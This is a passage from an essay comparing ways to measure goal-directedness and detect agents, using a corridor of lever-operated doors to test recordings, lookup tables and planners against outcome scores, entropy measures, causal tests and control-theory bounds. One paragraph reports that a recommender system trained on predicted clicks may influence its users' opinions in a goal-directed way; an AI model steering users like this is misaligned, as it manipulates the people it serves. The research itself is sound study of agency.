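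A mouse that tosses a coin scores 0, but its expected optimization power would be half a bit, because it finds the cheese half the time by luck. A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and they note that one could put a minus sign on the scores of policies that do worse than chance.

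The formula doesn't depend on how the system arrives at its actions, so a stored optimal policy gets the same score as a computed one. In the corridor with fixed wiring, suppose the utility U is 1 for reaching the end and 0 otherwise. Each of the 20 doors has two levers, and a policy attains the maximum utility of 1 only if it pulls the opening lever at every door. The most random policy with utility 1 therefore assigns probability 1 to each lever pulled in the recording. Each door contributes log 1 − log(1/2) = log 2, so the total is 20 log 2 ≈ 13.9 nats.

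MacDermott and colleagues prove that a policy gets the maximum score if it is the *unique* optimal policy, but the optimum in the corridor is not quite unique. Once a wrong lever has ended the attempt, every action is equally useless, so optimal policies can differ there. The most random optimal policy tosses a coin in those situations, so it predicts a stored lever badly. These ties don't affect the recording's score, because the average covers only situations that the recording reaches, and the recording never pulls a wrong lever. Its score is 20 log 2 nats, or 20 bits, which is exactly its optimization power with the coin-toss baseline.

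This result depends on the fixed wiring. In the mouse example, the cheese changes sides from run to run, so a mouse that always went left would find it half the time and score 0. If somebody rewired all 20 doors at random before each run and showed the new wiring on the sign, the recording and the position table would do no better than chance and would also score 0. The history table and the planner would still score 20 log 2. A measure of behaviour can therefore detect a recording if the modeller varies the environment enough, and some theorists go further and average scores over many environments. Such a measure still can't distinguish the history table from the planner, because they act the same way under every wiring.

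MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid where a system must reach one corner while wind pushes it towards a cliff. The optimal policy, in effect a table of the best move for each square, scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square. The score fell to 16.8 when the goal covered three squares, because success in an easier task is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit, but rose slightly to 18.9 with four. In a separate series of experiments, they made a policy choose random moves increasingly often, and its score fell almost to zero. These experiments are small, but they confirm that the score depends on the quality of the policy, and a lookup table can contain a policy of any quality.

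The score also depends on which variables the goal can involve. If the goal can be any function of the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. A recording that pulls 20 wrong levers would get the maximum score for the goal of pulling those 20 levers, which is the same sort of goal that Shah called weird and complicated. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing goals about states of the environment. For the same reason, they think it would be of little use to measure a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes.

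They acknowledge that a goal may predict behaviour well under one distribution of situations and badly under another. They suggest that looking at how a system behaves under interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave that to future work.

### Agents and devices

A system's behaviour can also be compared with what a simple mechanism would do. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from two kinds of description. A device is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent is whatever would best pursue a certain utility function. They combine all the device descriptions in one weighted average, M_d, and all the agent descriptions in another, M_g. Each average gives a probability to the observed behaviour. With equal prior probabilities for the two kinds, Bayes' rule gives

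P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

The devices in the experiments are small lookup tables that move a triangle around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device's only inputs are the kind of cell in front of the triangle (six possibilities) and the triangle's last move (four), so each table has 24 entries, and there are 4^24, or about 280 trillion, possible tables. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a best move towards it.

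When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the method classed it as a device with near certainty. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the method gave a probability of about 99.9% that it was an agent. The method still classed it as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the necessary 36, because the path was so complicated that a small lookup table could not easily produce it. When the triangle made 100 random moves, which neither kind of description explains well, the method gave a probability of 92% that it was a device.

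The experimenter can make the triangle follow any chosen sequence of moves. The "agent" moving to the magenta balloon may therefore have only been replaying a fixed sequence, and the method would not have detected this.

The same calculation works for the corridor. Suppose an observer treats position tables as the possible devices, with no prior expectation about their entries, and the far end as the only possible goal. The 20 doors are 20 separate situations, and the device description gives each observed lever probability 1/2, so M_d = 2^−20. An agent makes mistakes at some unknown rate, and averaging over all rates from 0 to 1 gives a probability of 1/21 for 20 correct levers in a row. The recording therefore counts as an agent with probability above 99.99%. Longer observation makes this worse. After n successful runs, the device description has probability (n + 1)^−20 and the agent description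 1/(20n + 1), so the odds in favour of an agent keep growing as the recording repeats the same levers.

The result depends heavily on which devices the observer considers. If the observer describes the actions as "pull the lever marked as the opener" and "pull the other one", a device doesn't need a separate entry for every door. The 20 levers then get the probability 1/21 too, which produces a tie. Orseau and colleagues expect such ties for thermostats, since "if the temperature is below the command, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the command". They call their definition relative for this reason, and they don't claim that every observer should reach the same probability.

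They also accept that it may be very natural to describe a purely reactive system in terms of goals. AlphaGo's policy network, like its value network, plays well without any search. A mechanical description of it would be a very long list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short. This is a good reason to use the shorter description to predict ordinary games, but it is not evidence of what the network would do if someone changed the rules. Kenton and colleagues see the same problem with objects that are optimal by accident, such as a rock that happens to block a pipe as well as possible.

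### Performance relative to capability

All the measures so far reward success, and a system may fail for lack of ability rather than lack of a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object to earlier work, including the maximum entropy measure, on these grounds. (Shah is one of the co-authors.) They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. If R is the average return that a system earns on a task, R_0 the return from random actions, and R_c the best return possible for something with the system's capabilities, then

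goal-directedness = (R − R_0) / (R_c − R_0).

A weak system that does its best scores 1, and one that acts at random scores 0.

Everitt and colleagues estimate R_c, the difficult quantity, from subtasks. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure each as often as it likes, with a random error whose standard deviation is a tenth of the block's height. In a separate subtask, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers use the errors from this subtask to simulate the towers the model would build if it measured just as carefully in the main task.

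Most models fell short of that standard. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was its only task, but it was no better than other models when it also had to work out the arrangement, so its goal-directedness was lower than theirs. Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but the definition can be applied to any model.

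This measure gives odd results for lookup tables. A natural subtask in the corridor is to open a single door. The position table opens whichever door it stands in front of, so the estimate of R_c is a success rate of 1. Its actual success rate is also 1, so it scores 1. The recording always begins with its first stored lever, whichever door it faces. If that lever opens 12 of the 20 doors, the recording appears to have a 60% chance at any door, and a simulation would predict that it gets through the corridor with probability 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000. In fact it always gets through, so its goal-directedness comes out at about 28,000, on a scale where 1 is supposed to be the maximum.

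Everitt and colleagues interpret any value above 1 as a sign that someone has misjudged the system's capabilities, and that is correct here. The recording can open door 13 only when it has just played its first 12 levers. The subtasks reveal this because they move the recording to a different starting point. They don't change the rules, so they reveal no fault in the position table.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

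Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can do so, partly on the basis of variations of the mouse example. In one, there is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a strategy as any. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They argue that optimal behaviour is indistinguishable from random behaviour in these cases, and that the maximum entropy measure is too permissive unless it is qualified.

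These cases are a weak objection to the measure. If every policy has the same expected utility, the most random one chooses uniformly at random, and every policy scores exactly 0. MacDermott and colleagues prove this for utilities that the decisions cannot influence, and the same result follows from the definition for the black-hole mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available in such a case, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but a score of 0 means that the goal does not help predict the behaviour, which is the right result for a mouse that can't affect what happens to it.

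The argument about how specifically to describe a goal is much stronger. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry, and a tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain time. If two goals would lead to the same actions in every observed situation, the observations aren't evidence for one over the other. In the unchanged corridor, "reach the far end", "go through twenty doors" and "pull these twenty levers" all fit the recording equally well. A researcher can prefer one of them for its simplicity or exclude some of them in advance, but the choice then comes from the researcher.

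Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They believe many different sets of weights can serve the same goal, but they acknowledge that the classifier may be at fault. Two artificial tasks and one kind of input are a narrow basis for a general claim, and other methods of reading a network might succeed.

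Interactions between agents are another problem. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become intractable. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather put systems into realistic simulations and watch how their behaviour develops under varying constraints. They still see a use for the existing measures, but only where the underlying assumptions are reasonable, and they want researchers to state those assumptions.

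Measures of behaviour favour the recording in the unchanged corridor, just as outcome scores do. Maximum entropy goal-directedness and the agent-or-device inference both give it the highest rating because, like the outcome score, they use only one environment, and the recording behaves exactly as the planner does there.

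## Tests that change the environment

Someone has to interfere with the system to tell the recording from the planner. The mildest way is to disturb a single run and see whether the system still reaches its target. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) builds this test into its definition of an optimizing system, which is one that tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed on the way. Yudkowsky's outcome score instead depends on how improbable the final state is, not on whether the system would still have reached it after a disturbance.

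### Disturbing a run

Flint's first example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1, then repeatedly calculates the slope of (x² − 2)² at the current guess x and takes a small step downhill. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps correct the error and the program still ends with the right answer. Most programs would crash or print nonsense if their data were overwritten this way.

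Flint overstates the example a little by allowing any number as the guess. With the step size in the essay's code, changing the guess to −1 sends the program to the negative square root of two, and changing it to 100 makes each step overshoot further than the last. But Flint also insists that every basin has an edge, so the example still works with a smaller basin.

A table of moving billiard balls fails the test because the balls come to rest somewhere else if someone nudges one. A satellite fails because it stays in its new orbit after a push. Filan's bottle cap fails because the water only stays where it is, and a molecule placed outside the bottle does not go back in.

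In the corridor, the position table passes because it reaches the far end from any of the 20 doors, and the door it stands at is the only thing about it that changes. The recording has both a door and a place on its tape, which gives 20 × 20 = 400 combinations. It is sure to reach the end from only the 20 in which the two numbers match. If the tape is ahead of the system, it runs out of levers before the last door. If the tape is behind, the remaining levers fit the remaining doors only by luck. So the recording fails when someone carries it back two doors, unless they also rewind the tape two places. The planner passes, and so does the history table if it is complete.

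Passing is weak evidence of agency, and Flint doesn't claim otherwise. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley passes, and so does a tree that keeps growing towards its full size after someone cuts off a branch. Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask which part of such a system does the optimizing, and compares this to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

Flint suggests that a system may be closer to being an agent when a microscopic change can give it a new target, as when someone alters the destination in a robot's memory. Kenton and colleagues reply that it isn't clear how this would identify an agent's decisions, since a change almost anywhere in a system alters its outcomes. The position table supports their objection. If someone rewrites only the entry for door 12, the system will finish at door 12 from any earlier door. It has a new target and still reaches it after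 being moved among those doors, but it is no more like the planner than before.

Flint treats a system and its surroundings as one whole, so swapping the levers at door 7 is a perturbation, like putting a barrier across a valley. The barrier stops a rolling ball but not a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. Flint would correctly say that the system with the robot is more robust, but robustness doesn't tell us whether a system copes because its old policy happens to be good enough or because it has found a new one.

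### Variables and their mechanisms

*Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, bases its causal test for agents on Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons. It defines agents as systems that would choose a different policy "if their actions influenced the world in a different way". For example, a firm sets its price to make a profit, and would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

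Structural causal models make this testable. A structural causal model is a list of variables, each of which depends on its direct causes and some random noise. It can be drawn as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The model for the mouse on the ice has three variables. D is the direction the mouse chooses, X is the square it ends up in, and U is 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The arrows run D → X → U.

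A *mechanised* model gives each of these object-level variables a partner, its mechanism, which fixes how the variable depends on its causes.

- The mechanism of X is the slip parameter p, the probability that the mouse ends up where it meant to go.
- The mechanism of U is q, the probability that the cheese is on the right.
- The mechanism of D is the mouse's policy.

Much work on causality assumes that mechanisms are independent of one another. For example, the law that relates air temperature to altitude is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one. Agents break this assumption because their policies depend on their environment, as a mouse's policy depends on the ice and the cheese. Kenton and colleagues use such dependence as evidence of an agent.

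An arrow from one mechanism to another can stand for ordinary learning. Suppose a program repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and receives a payout. Its policy in round 2 depends on what it picked and won in round 1, and what it won depended on the machines' odds. If we omit the first round's pick and payout from the diagram, we draw an arrow directly from the odds to the policy. A mechanism intervention then means changing the odds in every round, so that the program can learn about the change.

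### Two mice

A mouse that goes right finds the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and one that goes left finds it with the remaining probability. The first probability minus the second is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so going right is better when p and q are both above one half or both below it.

| p | q | Success going right | Success going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
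| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

One mouse is hardwired to go right, and another relearns its policy from repeated trials. In the original environment (the first row), both go right and find the cheese 70% of the time, so any measure of their behaviour there must give them the same score. The experimenter then lowers q to 0.1 and waits for any learning to settle. The hardwired mouse now finds the cheese 30% of the time, while the other has switched to going left and again finds it 70% of the time. Only the second mouse can have a decision in the model, because an arrow runs from q to its policy and none runs to the first mouse's.

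The evidence is a change in policy, not the success rate. If the experimenter also changes the ice so that p = 0.25, the two changes cancel out and the hardwired mouse returns to 70% without learning anything. The test avoids this by changing one mechanism at a time. It also has to try more than one new value, because if q falls only to 0.6, going right is still the better choice and even a mouse that can relearn has no reason to change its policy.

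### Why a response is not enough

Many things respond to changes in the world without aiming at any result. The test therefore checks for a special kind of arrow between mechanisms, which Kenton and colleagues call a terminal edge. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it meets two conditions.

1. V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter has stopped W from affecting anything further along.
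2. V's mechanism no longer responds to W's mechanism once the experimenter has stopped V from affecting anything.

The first condition separates what a system values for its own sake from what it values as a means. The second checks that the system responds because of the effects of its actions. To stop a variable from having effects, the experimenter changes the mechanisms of the variables it directly affects so that they no longer depend on it. In the mouse's world, setting p = 0.5 stops the mouse's choice from having effects, since the mouse is then as likely to slip as not. Setting q = 0.5 does the same for the mouse's position.

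The arrow from q to the relearning mouse's policy meets both conditions. The first holds automatically because nothing in the model lies beyond U. To test the second, the experimenter sets p to 0.5 and moves the cheese. The mouse then finds the cheese half the time whichever way it chooses, so it has no reason to change its policy.

The arrow from p to the policy fails the first condition. The mouse cares how slippery the ice is only because of the cheese. When q is 0.5, its position has no bearing on whether it finds the cheese, so it stops caring about the ice.

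### The algorithms and the theorem

Algorithm 1 runs these experiments on every pair of variables. It varies one variable in the pair, holds all variables outside the pair fixed, and draws an arrow if the other changes. It then cuts effects as described above to find which arrows between mechanisms are terminal.

Algorithm 2 identifies the agents from the resulting diagram. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges, directly or through others, belong to the same agent. For the relearning mouse, D is a decision, U is its utility, and X is neither. For the hardwired mouse, the algorithm finds no agent.

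A theorem says that the two algorithms recover the true diagram, including who is an agent and what each agent wants, under five assumptions.

1. Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to exactly one agent and contains at least one of each.
2. After any change of mechanisms, every agent makes the best possible choice in every situation, given what the other agents do.
3. When several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one.
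4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The proof shows why the fifth assumption is so strong. It starts with a real decision that has a utility somewhere downstream. The experimenter sets the mechanisms so that each variable on the path between them copies the one before it, and the utility is 1 exactly when the agent chooses 1. An optimal agent therefore chooses 1. The experimenter then reverses the last step, and the agent chooses 0, which reveals an arrow. When the experimenter cuts the decision off from its effects, all choices are equally good, so the agent always makes its favourite choice and the response disappears, as the second condition requires.

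The result is sound, but it concerns ideal agents, and no real mouse plays optimally after every change to its world. The fourth assumption, that only decisions respond for the sake of their effects, also comes close to assuming what the test is supposed to find out. Under weaker conditions the algorithms still find every decision, but Kenton and colleagues warn that the algorithms may also report decisions where there are none.

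The first assumption fails in some ordinary situations. If a person and a robot share a goal, the procedure counts them as a single agent. If an agent's choice affects another agent's utility but not its own, the procedure classifies the choice as a chance event and misses the agent making it. Kenton and colleagues give both examples and leave fixing these failures to future work.

Running the test on a large system would take a lot of work. In a reply under the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, one of them guesses that the work grows with the square of the number of variables. This is right for the number of pairs, but Algorithm 1 as written also goes through every setting of all the other variables, and the number of settings grows exponentially. The same reply says that the method's value is mostly conceptual, and a later one explains that an experiment can ground our thinking even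 if it is possible only in principle. MacDermott and colleagues also see drawbacks in having to decide by hand which variables are mechanisms and in getting only a yes-or-no result. For example, a mouse that relearns after the slightest change in the ice and one that relearns only when the cheese changes sides both count as agents.

The method can still expose mistakes in an ordinary causal diagram. Researchers had proposed rewarding recommender systems for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for actual clicks, to stop the systems from nudging users towards more predictable opinions. The ordinary diagram of this design shows no incentive to change users' opinions. But if the developers built the user model from past data, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predicted clicks, and therefore the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude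 that, in that case, the system may be influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

### Rocks, thermostats and frozen policies

The rock that blocks a pipe perfectly would not change its size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. The thermostat keeps its policy when someone replaces the heater with a cooler, so it is not an agent either. A policy learned by reinforcement is generally not an agent once training is over. Humans are agents on this definition, and they are easy to test because an experimenter can tell them what has changed.

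Kenton and colleagues argue that a thermostat counts as an agent if we include the process that created it, because that combined system adapts. If the designers had known that the "heater" would cool the room, they would have designed the thermostat differently. A reinforcement-learning system also counts as an agent if we include its training, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

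The same applies to the recording. If someone had swapped the levers at door 7 before the tape was made, and the maker had known, the tape would have a different seventh lever. So the tape and its maker together form an agent, though the tape alone is not one. Suppose instead that a tape was filled in by coin toss and happens to contain the right 20 levers. No change to the wiring would have changed any of the tosses, so there is no agent even when the creation process is included. The causal test distinguishes the two tapes, although they would get the same result on any outcome score or measure of behaviour.

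This also helps with Filan's puzzle about his liver. The bottle cap is the easy case, because a manufacturer who learned that bottle necks had become wider would make wider caps. Natural selection would have produced different livers if our ancestors had eaten different poisons, but not if banks paid interest differently. So the liver does not count as optimizing its owner's bank balance, even when we include the process that created it. The earlier repair, which treated the liver as the product of an optimizer, failed because it did not specify which changes the optimizer would have responded to.

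In a long comment under the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, a reader objects that most readers think of agents as physical objects, and that an object plus the process that made it is a very odd sort of object. That oddness seems harmless to me. My worry is that the claim makes every designed thing, even a bottle cap, part of some agent. The wider test shows where the adaptation happens, and it is misleading to carry the word "agent" back from the designer to the product. One of the paper's authors recognises the difference in a reply about spinal reflexes. The author says that a reflex reflects an "agentic" decision by evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers, but that a "proper agent" would be agentic in itself. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. The author admits to having only half-developed thoughts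 on how to define this.

### The objection to compression

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to the agent-or-device inference of Orseau and colleagues, which compares how well the two kinds of description compress a system's behaviour. First, there is nothing to compress when a system has only a few possible behaviours. The hardwired mouse, for example, makes only one choice between two actions, always in the same situation. With the same assumptions as in the corridor, n moves to the right have probability 1/(n + 1) under both the device description and the agent description, so the inference stays at fifty-fifty however many trials are run. Changing q once and observing whether the mouse relearns settles which description is right.

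Their second objection is that the inference uses only what a system actually does, so a system that is optimal by accident may pass for an agent. This is true of the inference as Orseau and colleagues used it, but not of compression in general. If an observer also records what the mouse does after the cheese has moved, "it goes where the cheese usually is" becomes a much better description of the relearning mouse than any fixed direction. The causal test has better evidence because the experimenter produces it by changing the environment.

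### The history table under the causal test

The history table is the hard case because it only looks up actions, yet it responds to an announced rule change as well as the planner does.

For door 7 alone, L is the lever that the system pulls, C is the cable that then moves behind the wall, and R is whether the door opens. Normally each lever moves its own cable, and the wiring determines which cable opens the door. The chain L → C → R has the same shape as the mouse's D → X → U, and the wiring is the mechanism of R. The sign is an automatic display at the entrance that always shows the current wiring.

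Suppose first that the sign is one of the object-level variables. The history table's policy is then its whole function from signs to levers, which a swap leaves unchanged. So no arrow runs into the policy, and the history table is not an agent. The planner is not an agent either if its map is one of the variables.

The sign responds to the wiring, but its display would keep updating in an empty corridor, so its response fails the second condition. If a person repainted the sign by hand and would stop if nobody read it, the test would detect an agent at the sign.

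If the model leaves out the sign, all that remains of the policy is which lever the system pulls at door 7, and this flips whenever the wiring does. The history table then looks just like the relearning mouse. But the second condition still applies. To test it, the experimenter disconnects the levers, so that a random cable moves no matter which lever the system pulls, and then swaps the wiring again. The sign still marks the lever that *would* open the door if it worked, and the history table still pulls it. Its choice keeps changing with the wiring even though it no longer makes any difference, so L is not a decision.

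A planner whose map shows that the levers are disconnected behaves differently. Its search finds both levers equally good, so it pulls its default lever for ties and no longer follows the wiring, which makes L a decision for the planner.

A larger lookup table can pass this causal test, so the test doesn't reliably tell a planner from a table. Suppose the sign has a second mark for each door, showing whether its levers are connected. Each door then has four possible markings, so there are 4^20 possible signs, and the table needs about 22 trillion entries for undisturbed runs. If its maker copies the planner's choices into those entries, the larger table also stops following the wiring when the levers are dead, and it passes. If its maker uses the rule "pull the marked lever" throughout, it fails.

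Both of these larger tables get through every corridor in which the levers work, and they do equally well where the levers don't. Whether they pass depends entirely on which lever they pull when none of them work. The planner would also fail if it broke ties by pulling the marked lever, and only the third assumption rules this out. I don't think the second condition is a mistake, since some such condition has to exclude things that respond for no purpose. But it can't distinguish a system that searches from one that looks things up, and the definition doesn't require it to.

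### Which variables to include

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the modeller includes. Their example has three variables: a blueprint, the thermometer that someone builds from it, and whether the thermometer's reading is correct. When the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and the correct reading is the utility. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the model instead leaves out whether the reading is correct, the designer seems to want a certain kind of thermometer for its own sake. The number of agents can also change. In a common type of reinforcement-learning system, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how good they are. A detailed model of this system contains two agents, while a coarser model contains one.

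In the forum discussion, one author expects that coarser variables will at least not change whether there is any agent. The larger history table, which passes the second condition, is a counterexample. There is an agent in the corridor when the model omits the automatic sign, but none when the model includes it.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) build on this relativity in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from a definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each part depends on a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame. For example, the boundary of a person holding a stick may or may not include the stick. To decide whether a system is the source of its actions, they rely on the causal test, whose result depends on the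 choice of variables. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to have that as its goal.

Abel and colleagues' argument about adaptation applies to the position table. A policy that maps each state to an action counts as adaptive if any change in output is enough, since it acts differently in different states, but it counts as fixed if adapting requires acting differently in the same state. They call their case purely philosophical and leave a formal proof for later. I think they are right that the label depends on the frame, but calling the choice of frame "arbitrary" is too strong. In every frame, the position table fails after an announced swap at door 7 and the planner succeeds. People who disagree about whether the history table is an agent can still agree on which levers it would pull under every intervention.

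In the long comment under the forum post, the commenter objects to the preceding step, which divides variables into object-level variables and mechanisms, because the formalism gives no way to tell them apart. In the recommender example, the model of the user is on the object level although it looks like a mechanism. The commenter also argues that a mechanism that nobody can change directly, and that can be observed only through its effects, is really a belief in the modeller's head. This second objection is weak for the mouse on the ice or any simulated environment, where an experimenter can set p and q to any value, but it is much stronger for a person's preferences.

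The commenter's third point is the most important for fixed policies. The method assumes that mechanisms change slowly, between runs, but a system that can reflect may change its policy in response to a single event. The same problem arises with any system that reads about the new rules during the run. A language model's weights are frozen after training, but it may act at once on a prompt that describes a change in the rules. We could say that its policy has changed, or that the same policy has received a different input. Freezing the weights does not settle this question, which also arose with the sign in the history table example.

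The authors' best reply is to use repeated runs as a guide. Whatever happens within a run is object-level, and whatever carries over from earlier runs belongs to the mechanisms. This rule is usable, and one author regrets not giving it more prominence in the paper. In the corridor, though, it makes the result depend on timing. A sign that the history table reads at the entrance is part of the run, so the table is not an agent. If the table had read the same sign the evening before and kept the result, the sign would count as part of the mechanism, and the larger table would be an agent. The same applies to the planner and its map. Agency seems unlikely to depend on whether a system did its reading the night before, so anyone who reports the result of a causal test should also list the variables.

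### Verdicts on the four corridor systems

The table below assumes that the systems pull the same 20 levers in the unchanged corridor, that the history table is complete, and that someone updates the planner's map whenever the sign changes. The last row includes a maker who knew how the corridor worked. For the history table and the planner, this maker would respond only to changes that the sign and the map cannot show, such as a new convention in which the marked lever ends the attempt.

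| Measure or test | Recording | Position table | History table | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome score, coin-toss baseline | 20 bits | 20 bits | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness, fixed wiring | 13.9 nats | 13.9 nats | 13.9 nats | 13.9 nats |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness, random wiring shown on the sign | 0 | 0 | 13.9 nats | 13.9 nats |
| Probability of being an agent rather than a device | above 99.99% | above 99.99% | above 99.99% | above 99.99% |
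| Performance relative to capability | about 28,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flint's test, system moved to another door | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Causal agent test, sign and map among the variables | no agent | no agent | no agent | no agent |
| Causal agent test, sign and map left out | no agent | no agent | agent only if it ignores the wiring when the levers are dead | agent, if its map shows dead levers and it breaks ties consistently |
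| Causal agent test, maker included | agent | agent | agent | agent |

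## Theorems on what a fixed policy can achieve

In the corridor with fixed wiring, a recording gets the same outcome score as a planner, although it would not respond if the wiring changed. How much this inability to respond lowers the recording's score depends on how much its environment varies. Some theorems limit what a policy can achieve without information about its environment. Others show what a policy must contain if it succeeds in many environments or at many tasks.

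### Average scores in a changing corridor

Suppose someone rewires all 20 doors at random before every attempt and shows the new wiring on the sign. Any policy that ignores the sign, including a recording and the position table, then averages about 1 bit, the same as a coin-tossing system, because a wrong lever ends the attempt before the system can learn from it. The history table and a planner with an up-to-date map still score 20 bits every time.

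The average depends on how often the wiring changes. If someone rewires the doors for only one attempt in ten, a recording made for the standard wiring averages 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1 = 18.1 bits. Averaging over environments is a demanding test only if the tester chooses environments that call for different actions.

### The Touchette–Lloyd bound

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a general limit on the value of feedback. They measure uncertainty about the state X of a system by its entropy,

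H(X) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a state that is known for certain has an entropy of 0. The mutual information I(X;C) is the average amount by which knowing the controller's action C reduces uncertainty about X. For a controller without feedback it is 0, because such a controller acts without regard to the state. The bound is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

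where ΔH_closed is the entropy that a controller with feedback removes, and ΔH_open is the most that any controller could remove without feedback. Each bit of information about the state is therefore worth at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

The simplest example is a random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an actuator that can only flip it or leave it alone. Without a measurement, the bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either action. A controller that measures the bit and flips it only if it is 1 always ends with 0, so one bit of information removes one bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, the measurement provides only 0.53 bits of information, and the controller removes exactly that much entropy.

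An actuator that can reset the bit to 0 removes the whole bit of entropy without any measurement, because both starting states lead to the same result. Fixed policies therefore do well in environments that funnel many starting states into one outcome, as a valley does with rolling balls. Touchette and Lloyd also prove that a controller that takes no measurements gains nothing by choosing its actions at random, since some single fixed action always does at least as well.

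The proof treats a controller with feedback as a collection of blind controllers. After a measurement, the average uncertainty about the state is H(X|C). The controller then takes one action, which can remove at most ΔH_open from any starting uncertainty, so at least H(X|C) − ΔH_open is left on average. Subtracting this from the original uncertainty H(X) gives the bound, because H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information.

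This argument works only if ΔH_open is the largest entropy reduction a blind controller can achieve across all starting distributions, as Touchette and Lloyd make explicit in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). For example, a ball may be equally likely to be in any of four pockets, numbered 0 to 3. Lever A tips a ball in pocket 1 into pocket 0. Lever B first swaps the two halves of the tray (0 with 2, and 1 with 3), then tips a ball in pocket 1 into pocket 0. Pulling either lever blind reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. A controller that knows which half the ball is in can always get it into pocket 0, so one bit of information lets it remove 1.5 bits more than the best blind action. The bound still holds because a blind controller could remove one bit if the ball were equally likely to start in pocket 0 or 1, and adding the one bit of information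 gives the 2 bits removed.

Some environments spread outcomes apart instead of bringing them together. Touchette and Lloyd simulate the logistic map, in which a number x between 0 and 1 becomes r·x·(1 − x) at every step. With r = 3.7825, the values jump about without settling, and small differences between two starting values grow. A feedback controller that slightly adjusted r whenever x came close to 0.7355 kept x there from step 50 until Touchette and Lloyd switched it off at step 150, after which x began to jump about again. If every available action spreads the possible states further apart, a blind controller, which acts without observing the state, can only add uncertainty. Replaying the adjustments from a successful run would work only if the new run started at almost exactly the same value and nothing disturbed it.

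### Bits of information and bits of score

The bound is easiest to apply to a version of the corridor in which the right lever lights a green lamp, a wrong one lights a red lamp, and the system moves on either way. Each door is then a bit that the system can flip or leave. With random wiring, a recording leaves 20 bits of uncertainty about the lamps. A system that reads the whole sign can remove all 20 bits, and one that reads the marks for m doors can remove at most m. The bound covers a single action, and the 20 lever pulls count as one because the sign is at the entrance. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions analogous results for repeated feedback. *Do-Divergence* gives a related bound for Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts gas molecules into one side of a container. To sort n molecules, the demon must take actions that share at least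 n bits of information with them.

But entropy measures how predictable an outcome is, and a predictable outcome may be a bad one. A system that reads the sign and pulls the wrong lever at every door gets 20 red lamps every time, and it removes as much entropy as the planner. For the same reason, a sensor that is always wrong is as useful as a perfect one in the flip-or-leave example. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis from entropy to more general convex cost functions.

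Nor does the limit of one bit per bit apply to outcome scores. In the original corridor, where a wrong lever ends the attempt, a system that reads part of the sign and guesses at the other doors gets these averages:

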